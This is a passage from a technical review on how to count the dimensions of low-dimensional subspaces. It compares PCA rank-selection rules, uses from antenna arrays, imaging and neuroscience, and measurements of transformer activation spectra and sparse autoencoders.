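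The variance of a very strong component inflates the threshold for all the others, an effect Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. They correct for it by subtracting each accepted component before testing the next, which lowers the threshold again. But on a power law such as the 1/i spectrum, the next variance is always at least 2.7 times the threshold as long as the remainder stays evenly spread over the coordinates, so the corrected rule keeps all 4,096 components. Dobriban and Owen thought that both the plain and the corrected rule kept too many components in a human genetics data set, and they added a stricter threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the improved versions remain sensitive to very large signals. A related method by Kritchman and Nadler (2008) skips the shuffling and tests each variance in turn against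 the prediction of random matrix theory, the source of the Marchenko-Pastur range.

Minimum description length (MDL) comes from a different problem, working out how many radio or sound sources a set of sensors is receiving. Wax and Kailath (1983), in *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria*, assumed that the noise is equally strong in every direction. If there are k sources, the d − k smallest true variances are then identical. Their rule picks the k that minimises

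n(d − k) log(a/g) + ½k(2d − k) log n,

where a is the arithmetic mean and g the geometric mean of the d − k smallest sample variances. (The formula is for complex-valued signals. For real numbers, 2d − k becomes 2d − k + 1.) The two means are equal only if the variances are, so the left-hand term penalises an uneven remainder. The other term penalises extra parameters. Wax and Kailath proved that under their assumptions the rule finds the true k as samples accumulate, whereas the older Akaike criterion, with a penalty that does not grow with n, tends to overshoot even with unlimited data.

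The problem is that the rule becomes more sensitive to slight structure as the number of samples n grows, because one term grows in proportion to n and the other only with log n. If the remainder is three directions with variances 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the penalty for unevenness is about 10 with 1,000 samples and about 100,000 with 10 million, while log n rises only from 7 to 16. On the 1/i spectrum with 10 million independent samples, the rule would keep roughly 3,900 of the 4,096 directions, and it would keep even more with more samples.

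Real sensors are rarely equally noisy. Fishler and Poor's *Estimation of the Number of Sources in Unbalanced Arrays* gives the example of electrodes at slightly different distances from a patient's skin. With unequal noise, the probability that the standard rule gives the wrong number of sources approaches one as the number of samples grows. The paper's modified rule fits a separate noise level for each sensor and recovers the right number, except when the data can't determine it. For example, if four sensors give uncorrelated readings with variances 11, 10.5, 9.5 and 10, the readings could be pure noise at four levels, or noise plus a source that only one sensor picks up. No amount of data would distinguish the two. Activations are harder still, because the remainder outside the subspace is correlated across coordinates, and even the modified rule would count those correlations as sources.

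Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, set themselves a different goal. They wanted the cut that best reconstructs a low-rank matrix hidden in white noise, which need not be the cut at its true rank. A component just above the noise points in a badly wrong direction, so including it can do more harm than leaving it out. For noise of standard deviation σ in each entry and a ratio β = d/n of at most 1, they proved that one should drop every singular value below λ*√n σ, where

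λ* = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square matrix, λ* is 4/√3, or about 2.31, compared with 2 for the upper edge of the noise. If σ is unknown, one can estimate it from the median singular value, assuming that most of the spectrum is noise. The threshold for a square matrix is then 2.858 times the median.

When samples far outnumber dimensions, λ* approaches √2. This is because keeping a direction adds its noise as well as its signal, so it reduces the error only if the signal variance exceeds the noise variance, which makes the total more than twice the noise. The rule assumes that the median component is noise, so it keeps every component with more than twice the median variance. On a 1/i spectrum, that is the first quarter of the components for any d, or 1,024 out of 4,096. This fraction follows from the shape of the spectrum and the assumption about the median. There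 is little reason to believe that assumption for activations, because the remaining components are also part of the network's own state.

The three rules all give ten dimensions when the remainder is flat, but on the power law they give 460, about 3,900 and 1,024. A researcher who applies one of them to activations should at least check that the tail of the spectrum looks like the noise that rule assumes.

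### Checks that need no noise model

Alternatively, a researcher can test the subspace on new data by running PCA on activations from some texts, projecting activations from other texts onto the top k components, and measuring how much of their variance remains. In the earlier example with 10,000 samples and a true direction of variance 2, the top component had a variance of 2.82 on the data used to find it. On new data its variance would be only 1.42, because the estimated direction is 50 degrees off. The difference shows how much of the apparent variance was due to chance.

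Reconstruction error doesn't select k by itself, because adding a direction never increases the error, on old data or new, and it keeps falling until k = d. Art Owen and Jingshu Wang's bi-cross-validation avoids this problem. It hides the block where some rows and columns of the matrix intersect, then predicts that block from the rest. Too many directions make the predictions worse, so the error has a minimum. Dobriban notes that parallel analysis was among the most accurate methods in Owen and Wang's comparison, even when the goal was to estimate the signal.

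The split-half check from the previous section tests whether the directions are reproducible. It needs a baseline, because large subspaces overlap by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. With k = 1,683 and d = 4,096, that is 0.41, so an average of 0.5 between the two halves would be poor agreement. A single unstable direction near the cutoff can push the largest angle close to 90 degrees, but it has less effect on the average.

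Similar singular value spectra do not show that two decompositions found the same directions. Wang and colleagues ran their decomposition of one layer's attention outputs five times, with a different 10 million tokens each time. The effective rank was 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and no singular value varied by more than about half a percent. The count is therefore stable for this kind of text, but checking whether the five runs found the same directions would require principal angles.

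When variances follow a power law, the number of reproducible directions also depends on the amount of data. On the 1/i spectrum, the variances of components k and k + 1 differ by a factor of only 1 + 1/k. The standard large-sample formula for independent Gaussian data implies that separating component k from its neighbours requires several times k² samples. About 27 estimated components would be within 30 degrees of their true directions with 10,000 samples, and about 870 with 10 million.

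## Low-dimensional models in signal processing, imaging and neuroscience

Engineers were using low-dimensional subspaces decades before anyone looked for them in language models. In engineering applications, the physics of the measurement usually determines what a dimension is, and often how many there can be. Neuroscience is more like interpretability because researchers don't know the number of dimensions beforehand. Neuroscientists still disagree about that number, even though their instruments have improved over the past ten years.

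### Directions of arrival

Suppose eight antennas stand in a line, half a wavelength apart, and receive radio signals from two distant transmitters. A wave arriving at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches each antenna slightly later than the one before, which shifts its phase by π sin θ from one antenna to the next. The eight phases, written as complex numbers, form the steering vector a(θ). Anyone who knows where the antennas are can calculate it for every angle before receiving any signal.

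At each moment the array's reading is

x = s₁a(θ₁) + s₂a(θ₂) + ε,

where s₁ and s₂ are the momentary strengths of the two signals. The strengths fluctuate, but the steering vectors stay the same for as long as the transmitters stay put, so the noise-free readings lie in a two-dimensional subspace. If the signals are uncorrelated and the noise is white, meaning that it has the same variance σ² in every antenna and is uncorrelated between antennas, the covariance matrix is

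R = p₁a(θ₁)a(θ₁)ᴴ + p₂a(θ₂)a(θ₂)ᴴ + σ²I.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average powers of the signals, and H denotes the conjugate transpose. The two signal terms together have rank 2, and the last term adds σ² in every direction. Two eigenvalues of R (the variances along its principal components) therefore exceed σ², and the other six equal it. *Direction of Arrival Estimation* (2025) describes this split as the foundation of all subspace methods. With transmitters at 0 and 30 degrees, powers of 2 and 1, and noise variance 1, the eigenvalues are 17, 9 and six 1s.

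Ralph Schmidt turned this split into an algorithm called MUSIC, short for multiple signal classification. According to IEEE's *Multiple signal classification*, he introduced it in a technical report in 1979 and published it in a journal in 1986. It has three steps:

1. Estimate R from many readings and compute its principal components.
2. Choose the number of sources, k, for instance by minimum description length. Put the 8 − k weakest components into a matrix Uₙ. Their span is the noise subspace.
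3. For every angle θ, compute P(θ) = 1 / (a(θ)ᴴUₙUₙᴴa(θ)), and report the angles of the k highest peaks.

The denominator is the squared length of the part of a(θ) that lies in the noise subspace. At a true source angle, a(θ) lies entirely in the signal subspace, which is perpendicular to the noise subspace, so the denominator is zero. P(θ) therefore has a peak there, as *Analysis and Design of Nonuniform Arrays for Direction Finding* (2018) explains. In the example, the denominator is 0 at 0 and 30 degrees. At 14.5 degrees it is 8, the full squared length of the steering vector. With a finite number of readings, the denominator never reaches zero, so the peaks are high but finite.

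MUSIC also avoids the rotation problem, which is that a subspace doesn't determine a basis. If the two transmitters are close together, their steering vectors overlap and the top two principal components are mixtures of both. MUSIC finds where the estimated subspace meets the curve of all possible steering vectors, which the engineer already knows, so it never has to interpret the individual components. With half-wavelength spacing, any eight steering vectors for different angles in front of the array are linearly independent, so the plane spanned by two of them contains no others. This also limits eight antennas to seven sources, because the steering vectors of eight sources would span the whole space and leave no noise subspace.

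The method fails predictably when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose the second arrival is an echo of the first from a nearby building, so that s₂ = cs₁ at every moment. The signal part of R then has rank 1, and its single direction is a(θ₁) + ca(θ₂). That sum is not a steering vector for any angle, so the exact peaks disappear. Engineers can restore the missing dimension by averaging the covariance over overlapping groups of antennas. If the noise is unequal, they can record it while the transmitters are off and rescale the readings to make it white. To check a system, they put a transmitter at a known bearing and see whether the peak appears there.

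### Mixed pixels and moving objects

A hyperspectral camera measures the brightness of each pixel at perhaps 200 wavelengths, so a pixel is a vector with d = 200. Seen from an aircraft, one pixel may cover several square metres of ground that contain more than one material. The linear mixing model treats its spectrum as an average,

x = w₁m₁ + … + wₚmₚ + ε,

where the m's are the spectra of the p materials and the w's are the shares of the pixel's area that they cover. The shares cannot be negative and must sum to 1. In a scene of soil, grass, water and asphalt, the noise-free pixels lie in the four-dimensional subspace spanned by the four spectra. Since the shares sum to 1, three of them determine the fourth, and the pixels fill a tetrahedron with a pure material at each corner. Centring the data lowers the count from four dimensions to three.

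PCA can find the flat set that contains the tetrahedron, but not the corners. Unmixing programs find the corners by looking for the most extreme pixels, which works if some pixels are nearly pure, or by looking for the smallest tetrahedron that encloses the data. An analyst can then compare the corners with laboratory spectra of known minerals and plants, and the estimated shares with a ground survey.

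The noise in a hyperspectral image is stronger at some wavelengths than at others, partly because water vapour absorbs light. Analysts often estimate the noise from differences between neighbouring pixels, which mostly show the same material, and rescale the data before running PCA. A worse problem is that the linear mixing model does not always hold. Light that bounces from a leaf to the soil before reaching the camera carries the product of the two spectra, which need not lie in their span. Dry grass and wet grass also have different spectra, so a scene with four named materials may need more than four dimensions.

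In video, geometry can limit the dimension of point tracks. Suppose a program tracks points on a rigid object through 100 frames. It records two image coordinates per frame, so each track is a vector of 200 numbers. A camera is affine if it maps a point with object coordinates (X, Y, Z) to the image position M_f(X, Y, Z, 1) in frame f, where M_f is a 2 × 4 matrix. This matrix depends on how the camera and object are placed in that frame but is the same for every point on the object. Stacking the 100 matrices gives a 200 × 4 matrix M, and every track equals M(X, Y, Z, 1). Each track is therefore a weighted sum of the same four columns, so the tracks span at most four dimensions however long the video is.

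Subtracting the average position of the points in each frame removes one dimension. Carlo Tomasi and Takeo Kanade used this three-dimensional form in 1992 to recover an object's shape and motion from video. The SVD of the tracks determines the shape only up to an invertible matrix, so a stretched or slanted version of the object fits equally well. Tomasi and Kanade chose the right version by requiring the camera's horizontal and vertical axes to be perpendicular and equal in length in every frame.

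The noise consists of small tracking errors, plus occasional large ones when the program jumps to a different point. The model is easy to test on held-out data because, once M is known, a new point's positions in two frames are generally enough to determine X, Y and Z, and the model then predicts its positions in the other 98 frames. Real cameras are only approximately affine, and the approximation is poor when an object's depth is large compared with its distance from the camera. A second object that moves independently has its own subspace, so the two together can take up eight dimensions.

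### Magnetic resonance imaging

An MRI scanner measures an image's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Collecting them takes time, and the patient has to lie still throughout. A faster scan skips most of the coefficients, but infinitely many images then agree with the measurements. Choosing among them requires a prior, an assumption about images made before seeing the data. Two common kinds of prior match two of the claims about activations.

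A sparsity prior corresponds to the sparse-sum claim. It assumes that each image is a sum of relatively few patterns from a large known set, typically wavelets, which are localized ripples of different sizes. If 5% of the coefficients in a 256 × 256 image matter, the image depends on about 3,300 values and their positions instead of 65,536 values. The reconstruction program searches for an image that agrees with the measurements and whose wavelet coefficients have a small sum of absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which this recovers the image.

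Recovery also depends on which measurements the scanner skips. Skipping every second row of Fourier coefficients adds a shifted copy of the image, and the copy is as sparse as the original, so the prior can't remove it. Skipping at random spreads the error over many wavelet coefficients, where it resembles noise.

A low-rank prior assumes that a series of images, such as the frames of a film of a beating heart, lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Take 100 frames of 128 × 128 pixels and make each frame a column of a matrix with 16,384 rows. If all the frames are weighted sums of ten fixed images, the matrix has rank at most 10. An n × T matrix of rank k has k(n + T − k) free parameters, which here is 164,740, about a tenth of the 1,638,400 entries. In principle, a scanner could therefore skip measuring up to 90% of the coefficients, although reliable reconstruction requires more measurements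 than this minimum. The scanner must also skip different coefficients in different frames, because the low-rank prior cannot recover a coefficient that is missing from every frame.

As with the claims about activations, a film can be low-rank without being sparse, or sparse without being low-rank. For example, a film that repeats one detailed photograph has rank 1 but isn't sparse. If a single bright dot jumps to a new place in every frame, the film is sparse but doesn't have low rank. Many heart scans are partly low-rank and partly sparse, so some programs split the film into a low-rank background and sparse changes, much as robust PCA splits a matrix.

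Most of the noise is thermal, from the patient's body and the electronics, and it is nearly white in the raw measurements. Researchers test a prior by making a complete scan, discarding some of the measurements, and comparing the reconstruction with the complete image. A small average error is weak evidence for medical purposes, since a program could erase a tiny lesion and barely change the average. A better test is whether radiologists reach the same diagnoses from both images.

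### Low rank without a simple cause

In the antenna and motion examples, low rank has a known cause. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) argues that it is unsafe to infer such a cause just because a large matrix has approximately low rank. People often make this inference, for example when they attribute the low rank of film ratings to a few genres or that of document data to a few topics.

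Their basic model gives row i a hidden variable αᵢ and column j a hidden variable βⱼ, and sets the entry to f(αᵢ, βⱼ) for some smooth function f. For ratings, α would describe a person and β a film. Suppose that both are single numbers between −1 and 1, and that f is e^(αβ). Then

e^(αβ) = 1 + αβ + α²β²/2 + α³β³/6 + …

Each term is a function of α times a function of β, so it contributes a matrix of rank 1. The first six terms give every entry to within 0.002, for a matrix of any size. The entries range from 0.37 to 2.72, so this rank-6 approximation is excellent. The number six depends on the smoothness of the function and the error one is willing to accept, and has no meaning in terms of people or films.

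With many hidden variables, a series like this can need an enormous number of terms. Udell and Townsend claimed that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the required rank grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's size, however many hidden variables there are. Stanislav Budzinskiy (2024) refuted their argument but proved similar bounds for narrower classes, including functions that depend only on the inner product of α and β or only on the distance between them. The general claim is therefore in doubt, but the small example and Budzinskiy's classes are enough to support the warning about causes.

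Another of their theorems assumes no model. For any n × n matrix X and any ε between 0 and 1, some matrix of rank at most about 72 log(2n + 1)/ε² differs from X by at most ε‖X‖ in every entry, where ‖X‖ is the operator norm. The proof writes each entry as an inner product of two vectors, then projects all the vectors into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their inner products. The constants are large, so for ε = 0.1 the rank in the theorem is below n only when n exceeds about 87,000.

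This theorem covers even the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, because it bounds the largest error in any single entry, while PCA measures the sum of the squared errors. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best rank-n/10 approximation to the n × n identity still misses 90% of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix that is approximately low-rank when measured by its largest error can therefore be as far from low-rank as possible when measured by squared error. The two measures agree much better when the entries are all of similar size, as in the e^(αβ) example.

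### Neural manifolds

Neuroscientists record many neurons at once and treat the activity of N neurons at one moment as a point in N-dimensional space. The points often stay close to a set of much lower dimension, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold. The term can mean a curved set or just a subspace found by PCA.

Recordings from the brain areas that control movement are a typical case. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* counts the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the activity of monkeys' neurons. For single tasks, the average was between 2.2 and 3.8, depending on the animal and the area. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the count rose to about 5 in the primary motor and somatosensory areas and to 8 in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan movements.

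It's tempting to conclude that the brain controls movement with a handful of variables. Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued in 2015 that a small count may say more about the experiment than about the brain. In a reaching experiment, the conditions may differ only in the direction of the reach and the time since it began. If firing rates change smoothly with both, nearby conditions produce nearly the same activity, and the experiment contains only a limited number of distinguishable patterns. The dimension cannot be much larger than that number. Their theory, which they published in full with colleagues in 2017, puts the limit at roughly

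(L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × …,

where L is the range over which a task variable runs and ℓ is the distance over which activity stays similar.

Suppose a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and activity stays similar for about 100 milliseconds and about 90 degrees of direction. The limit is then 6 × 4, or about 24 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Recording 10,000 neurons instead of 100 would not raise it. If the measured dimension is close to 24, the experiment was too simple to reveal any limit in the circuit. A measured dimension of 3 would be more informative, because the task allowed many more dimensions.

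The monkey results fit this argument, since pooling the tasks raised the dimension in all three areas. But the tasks alone don't explain the dimension, because pooling them added far more dimensions in premotor cortex than in the other two areas.

Some neural activity seems low-dimensional even by a stricter test. *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep* applies a cross-validated form of PCA to recordings from sleeping mice, to separate variance shared across neurons from fluctuations specific to individual neurons. Prediction accuracy peaked at about 22 components. The first two accounted for 68% of the shared variance, and much of the shared activity followed the animals' brain state.

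### More images and more neurons

If simple tasks cap the dimension, a test of the brain's own limits needs a rich set of stimuli. Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images and recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. A neuron's response to an image varies from one showing to the next, so ordinary PCA would mix that noise into the spectrum. The researchers dealt with this by showing every image twice:

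1. They computed principal components from the responses to the first showing.
2. They projected the responses to both showings onto those components.
3. For each component, they measured how the two projections varied together across images. Noise that is independent between showings averages out to zero, so what remains estimates the variance due to the images.

The variance of the n-th component fell roughly as 1/n, with no point at which the signal stopped. The dimension counts in the earlier table ranged from 48 to 3,748 for this same power law, so the finding doesn't give a single number of dimensions, but it does rule out a small subspace that holds nearly all of the response. In simulations where the true spectrum was known, the method recovered it, while ordinary PCA overestimated the largest variances and missed the power law.

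The team also proved a result that may explain why the variances fall at about this rate. If the images vary along D dimensions and the spectrum falls as 1/n^α, the neural response can be smooth only if α is at least 1 + 2/D. With a slower fall, fine details would dominate, and a tiny change in an image could change the response completely. Natural images have a large D, which puts the limit close to 1. The theory predicts faster decay for images that vary along fewer dimensions, and the experiments confirmed it. This is more convincing than a power law alone, because the researchers changed the presumed cause and the spectrum changed as predicted.

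Later work mostly supports high dimensionality but disputes the exact law. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, which develops new estimators for noisy data, finds that two power laws fit the mouse responses better than one, with later components falling off faster than Stringer and colleagues reported. In macaques, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1, but from only 166 neurons, too few to be sure that the estimate has converged. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) finds a power law in human visual cortex across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. After the researchers aligned responses between people, many of these dimensions matched, which would be unlikely if they were noise.

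*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applies a nonlinear estimator to the same mouse data to test whether the responses lie on a curved set of low intrinsic dimension, for which PCA would count too many dimensions. The estimate was about 150, which agreed with the participation ratio and suggests that the set is close to flat. For a random 32 of the 2,800 images, the estimate was about 15, as one would expect from Gao and Ganguli's argument, since fewer images allow fewer dimensions.

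The number of neurons may matter as much as the number of images. Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to one million neurons across the mouse cortex while the animals moved freely on a treadmill or groomed. They used shared variance component analysis, which divides the neurons into two groups and looks for pairs of directions, one in each group, whose activity varies together. A dimension counts as reliable if the two directions still vary together at time points that weren't used to find them. Their published *scaling_analysis* package includes this test, which should exclude noise private to single neurons.

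The number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance. But over 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input, according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, acknowledges that nobody knows what these dimensions do. The checks show that the signals are reproducible, but not that the brain uses them.

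Other groups have since found a limit. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice facing a plain grey screen, with 125 to 520 neurons in each. They used an exact formula for the participation ratio,

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, both divided by the average variance of a neuron. The quantity v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are. If m and s don't change as N grows, D approaches 1/(m² + s²). For example, with v = 1, m = 0 and s = 0.05, D is 102 for 275 neurons and 370 for 10,000, and it cannot exceed 400.

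In the recordings, s contributed much more than m, so many weak and varied correlations lowered the dimension far more than a signal common to all the neurons did. Extrapolating the formula, Dahmen and colleagues concluded that D levels off by a few thousand neurons, at a value of at least several hundred. They tested the extrapolation on calcium imaging of mouse frontal cortex, where a prediction from 275 neurons agreed well with measurements from 10,000. The formula also fits an older result from *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016). In the taste cortex of rats, dimension grew linearly with the number of neurons, as D does when N is small.

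Zebrafish larvae are small enough for researchers to image almost the whole brain. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues analysed about 2,000 small clusters of neurons per fish and also found that the participation ratio reaches a maximum as the sample size N grows. But when they plotted each component's variance against its rank divided by N, random samples of different sizes gave almost the same curve. If the curve stays the same, the number of components above a given variance grows in proportion to N.

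Both findings can be true because the participation ratio gives small variances almost no weight. In a hypothetical spectrum whose r-th variance is N/r, increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the participation ratio only from 34 to 126, but raises the number of components with variance above 10 from 100 to 100,000. Dahmen and colleagues make the same point about the study by Manley's team, whose method counts significant components without weighting them by variance.

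That may not settle the disagreement, though. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis*, a preprint, applies the same type of analysis that Manley and colleagues used to earlier recordings from mouse cortex, not the million-neuron ones, and finds that the reliable dimension does level off. It seems safe to say that spontaneous activity in the mouse cortex has hundreds of dimensions by the participation ratio, but whether the number of weaker ones has any limit is an open question.

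The dimension also changes within a single recording, which one value for the whole session would not show. Dahmen and colleagues divided each session into periods of steady activity and found that the participation ratio typically differed by about half or more between periods.

### Oscillations that PCA creates

Even when a few components capture most of the variance, their shapes can be misleading. Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation. This can happen when the data are smooth, meaning that values close together in time or space are similar, or when a pattern occurs at different times or places in different samples. Nearly all neural recordings have at least one of these properties.

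As a simple example, suppose that many neurons follow independent random walks, so that each neuron's activity at each moment is its previous value plus a random step. The neurons share no signal and none of them oscillates. After subtracting each neuron's average over time, the principal components of a large population can be calculated exactly. Their time courses are cosines, with half a cycle over the recording for the first, one cycle for the second, and one and a half for the third. These three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

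Three components retain 83% of the variance in a population of independent neurons, and the participation ratio is only 2.5. Plotting the second component against the first gives an arc that looks like a trajectory through a low-dimensional space. The arc appears because the drift is slow, which makes neighbouring moments similar. A longer recording of the same random walk would give the same shapes and percentages.

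Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation does not catch the problem. Components found in half of the neurons do well on the other half because its activity is just as smooth. A better test is to run PCA on artificial data with the same smoothness but no oscillation. If the same waves appear, the waves in the recording are not evidence of a rhythm in the brain. In a commentary on the result, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) attribute such errors to dimensionality reduction optimizing particular statistical properties of the data, which may not match the intuitive explanation.

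### The assumptions behind these uses

Methods in these fields rely mostly on five assumptions. If the process that generates the data is known, researchers know what a dimension stands for and often which basis to choose. If the noise is white, the signal appears as a break in the spectrum. If the subspace stays fixed, researchers can pool samples to estimate it, and if its rank is far below the number of sensors, enough directions remain to observe the noise. Finally, if an independent check is available, it can expose a subspace that fits the data for the wrong reason.

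| Assumption | Antenna arrays | Hyperspectral pixels | Rigid motion | MRI | Neural recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known generating process | Yes, wave physics | Approximately, mixing by area | Yes, camera geometry | Known for the measurement, assumed for the image | No |
| White noise | Nearly, or after rescaling | After rescaling | Roughly, apart from tracking jumps | Nearly | No, so researchers use repeated stimuli or split the neurons |
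| Fixed subspace | While the sources stay put | If each material's spectrum is constant | While the object stays rigid | Under a low-rank prior, within one scan | Varies with the task and the animal's state |
| Rank far below the number of sensors | 2 of 8 in the example | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 10 for 100 frames in the example | In simple tasks, but disputed for spontaneous activity |
| Independent check | Transmitters at known bearings | Laboratory spectra and ground surveys | Held-out positions | Complete scans and diagnoses | Repeated stimuli, held-out data and behaviour, though the role of most dimensions is unknown |

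## What the spectra of transformer activations show

Most measurements count against the flat-subspace claim for the residual stream, whose activations spread over nearly all its dimensions in most of the models tested. The outputs of attention blocks fit the claim better, although their "low-dimensional" subspaces still have well over a thousand dimensions.

### Three sites in one layer

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. The table gives two of their measures for three sites in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B: the effective rank (computed from the singular values) and the number of top components that recover 99% of the loss.

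| Site | Effective rank | Components that recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% of 4,096, or 2,500 | 39.1%, or about 1,600 |
| MLP output | about 90%, or 3,700 | 95.3%, or about 3,900 |
| Residual stream | about 90%, or 3,600 | 96.9%, or about 3,970 |

The right-hand column probably understates the contrast, because recovering 99% is a stricter standard when zeroing does less damage. Zeroing one attention output out of 32 should do far less damage than zeroing the residual stream, which erases everything the model has computed about a token so far.

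The 2025 version of the same paper, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, also gives a figure of 60%, but as the share of components needed to reach 99% of the variance. The February 2026 revision uses effective rank instead. The two measures happen to agree for these attention outputs, but they don't always, and for the 1/i power law in the earlier table they were 92% and 77% respectively.

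Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on other models and kinds of text. These are some of the effective ranks, as percentages of each model's d:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia 160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
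| Qwen3 8B, code from GitHub | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, and the lowest of the three sites in all but the last two rows, where the residual stream ranks lower still. The nearly full rank of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream is therefore not a general rule. The residual stream ranks lower in those two rows possibly because a few of its coordinates take very large values, which would reduce its effective rank without removing the variance in any other direction.

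### Where the low rank of attention comes from

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads per block, and each produces 128 numbers per token. Together, these numbers form a vector Z of length 4,096. The block multiplies Z by the learned output projection matrix W to get the attention output O = ZW. O also has length 4,096, and the architecture doesn't confine it to a lower-dimensional subspace.

To find out whether the heads or the matrix were responsible, Wang and colleagues split the variance of O into two factors. Take a direction e of length 1 in the output space and let v = We. Then

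variance of O along e = (variance of Z along v) × (length of v)²,

where the first factor uses v rescaled to length 1. That factor measures how much the heads vary, and the other measures how strongly the matrix amplifies or suppresses the result. If the heads vary equally in two directions but the matrix shrinks one of them to a tenth, the output has 100 times less variance in that direction.

Among the top components, the variance of O closely follows the variance of Z. The steep fall in the tail comes mainly from W, which produces almost no output in some directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the heads write into overlapping subspaces. Thirty-two subspaces of 128 dimensions each fill 4,096 dimensions only if none of them overlap. This is a reasonable account of the geometry, but it doesn't explain why training makes the heads overlap.

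The weights are the same for every input, so they suppress the same directions whatever the text. The Qwen3 8B figures are consistent with this. The effective rank of the attention output was nearly the same on Chinese text (2,356) and code (2,410), while that of the residual stream fell from 3,140 to 2,000.

### Unused dictionary entries

Low rank is associated with a practical problem in sparse autoencoders, that many entries in a trained autoencoder's dictionary of directions are dead. Wang and colleagues count an entry as dead if it is never active over 10 million tokens. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 entries on several sites in Llama 3.1 8B and varied how many entries could be active at once.

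| Site | Effective rank | Dead, 32 active | Dead, 64 active | Dead, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

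In every layer, the attention output has far more dead entries than the residual stream. Effective rank can't be the only cause, because the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active entries, 46% of entries are dead at one layer and 0.3% at the other.

An autoencoder's entries normally start as random directions in the full space, many of them pointing largely where the data hardly vary. Wang and colleagues proposed starting them in the right place, a method they call active subspace initialization:

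1. Centre a sample of activation vectors and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the top 768 right singular vectors. Anything from 256 to 2,048 worked about as well.
3. Project every random starting entry onto the span of those vectors.
4. Set the encoder, which decides how active each entry is, to the transpose of the dictionary, and train as usual.

Training can still move the entries out of the subspace. With 50 active entries at layer 15, the standard method left about 16,100 of the 32,768 entries dead, while the new method left four. An older remedy, which adds a term to the training loss to discourage dead entries, left 55. When Wang and colleagues used a random subspace of the same size, the results were worse on every measure, so it matters that the entries start where the data vary.

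With a million entries, the initialization alone was not enough to prevent dead entries. Common optimizers keep a running average of past gradients for each entry, and this average becomes outdated while the entry is inactive. Combining the initialization with an optimizer that updates an entry only when it is active cut the share of dead entries from 87% to below 1%.

In the experiment with 32,768 entries, the number of live entries nearly doubled, but the reconstruction error fell by only 5%. A blind rating of 50 entries from each autoencoder found them about equally easy to interpret. The method also helps little on the residual stream, or when training begins with many active entries and gradually allows fewer. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between low rank and dead entries but say they have not worked out the causal mechanism.

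With either initialization, no live entry had a cosine above 0.15 with the subspace of directions where attention outputs vary least. Either the signals there are too weak for an autoencoder to learn, or the network stores no separate features there.

### Whether different texts share a subspace

All these counts pool many texts, so a model that uses the same 3,600 directions on every text can have the same count as one that uses a different set of 1,000 on each. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the directions themselves.

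An informal experiment on Llama 3 8B did this for the residual stream. Its author, a self-described beginner, took one text at a time:

1. Collect the residual stream vectors of all tokens at all layers in one matrix, and compute its SVD.
2. Run the model on the text again, projecting the residual stream at every layer onto the top n right singular vectors.
3. Find the smallest n at which the model gives the text at least as high a probability as it did without the projection.

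The subspace had around 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, and 1,886 for one short text about the meaning of life. When the model generated new text inside that subspace, the text stayed roughly on topic, but its grammar was damaged.

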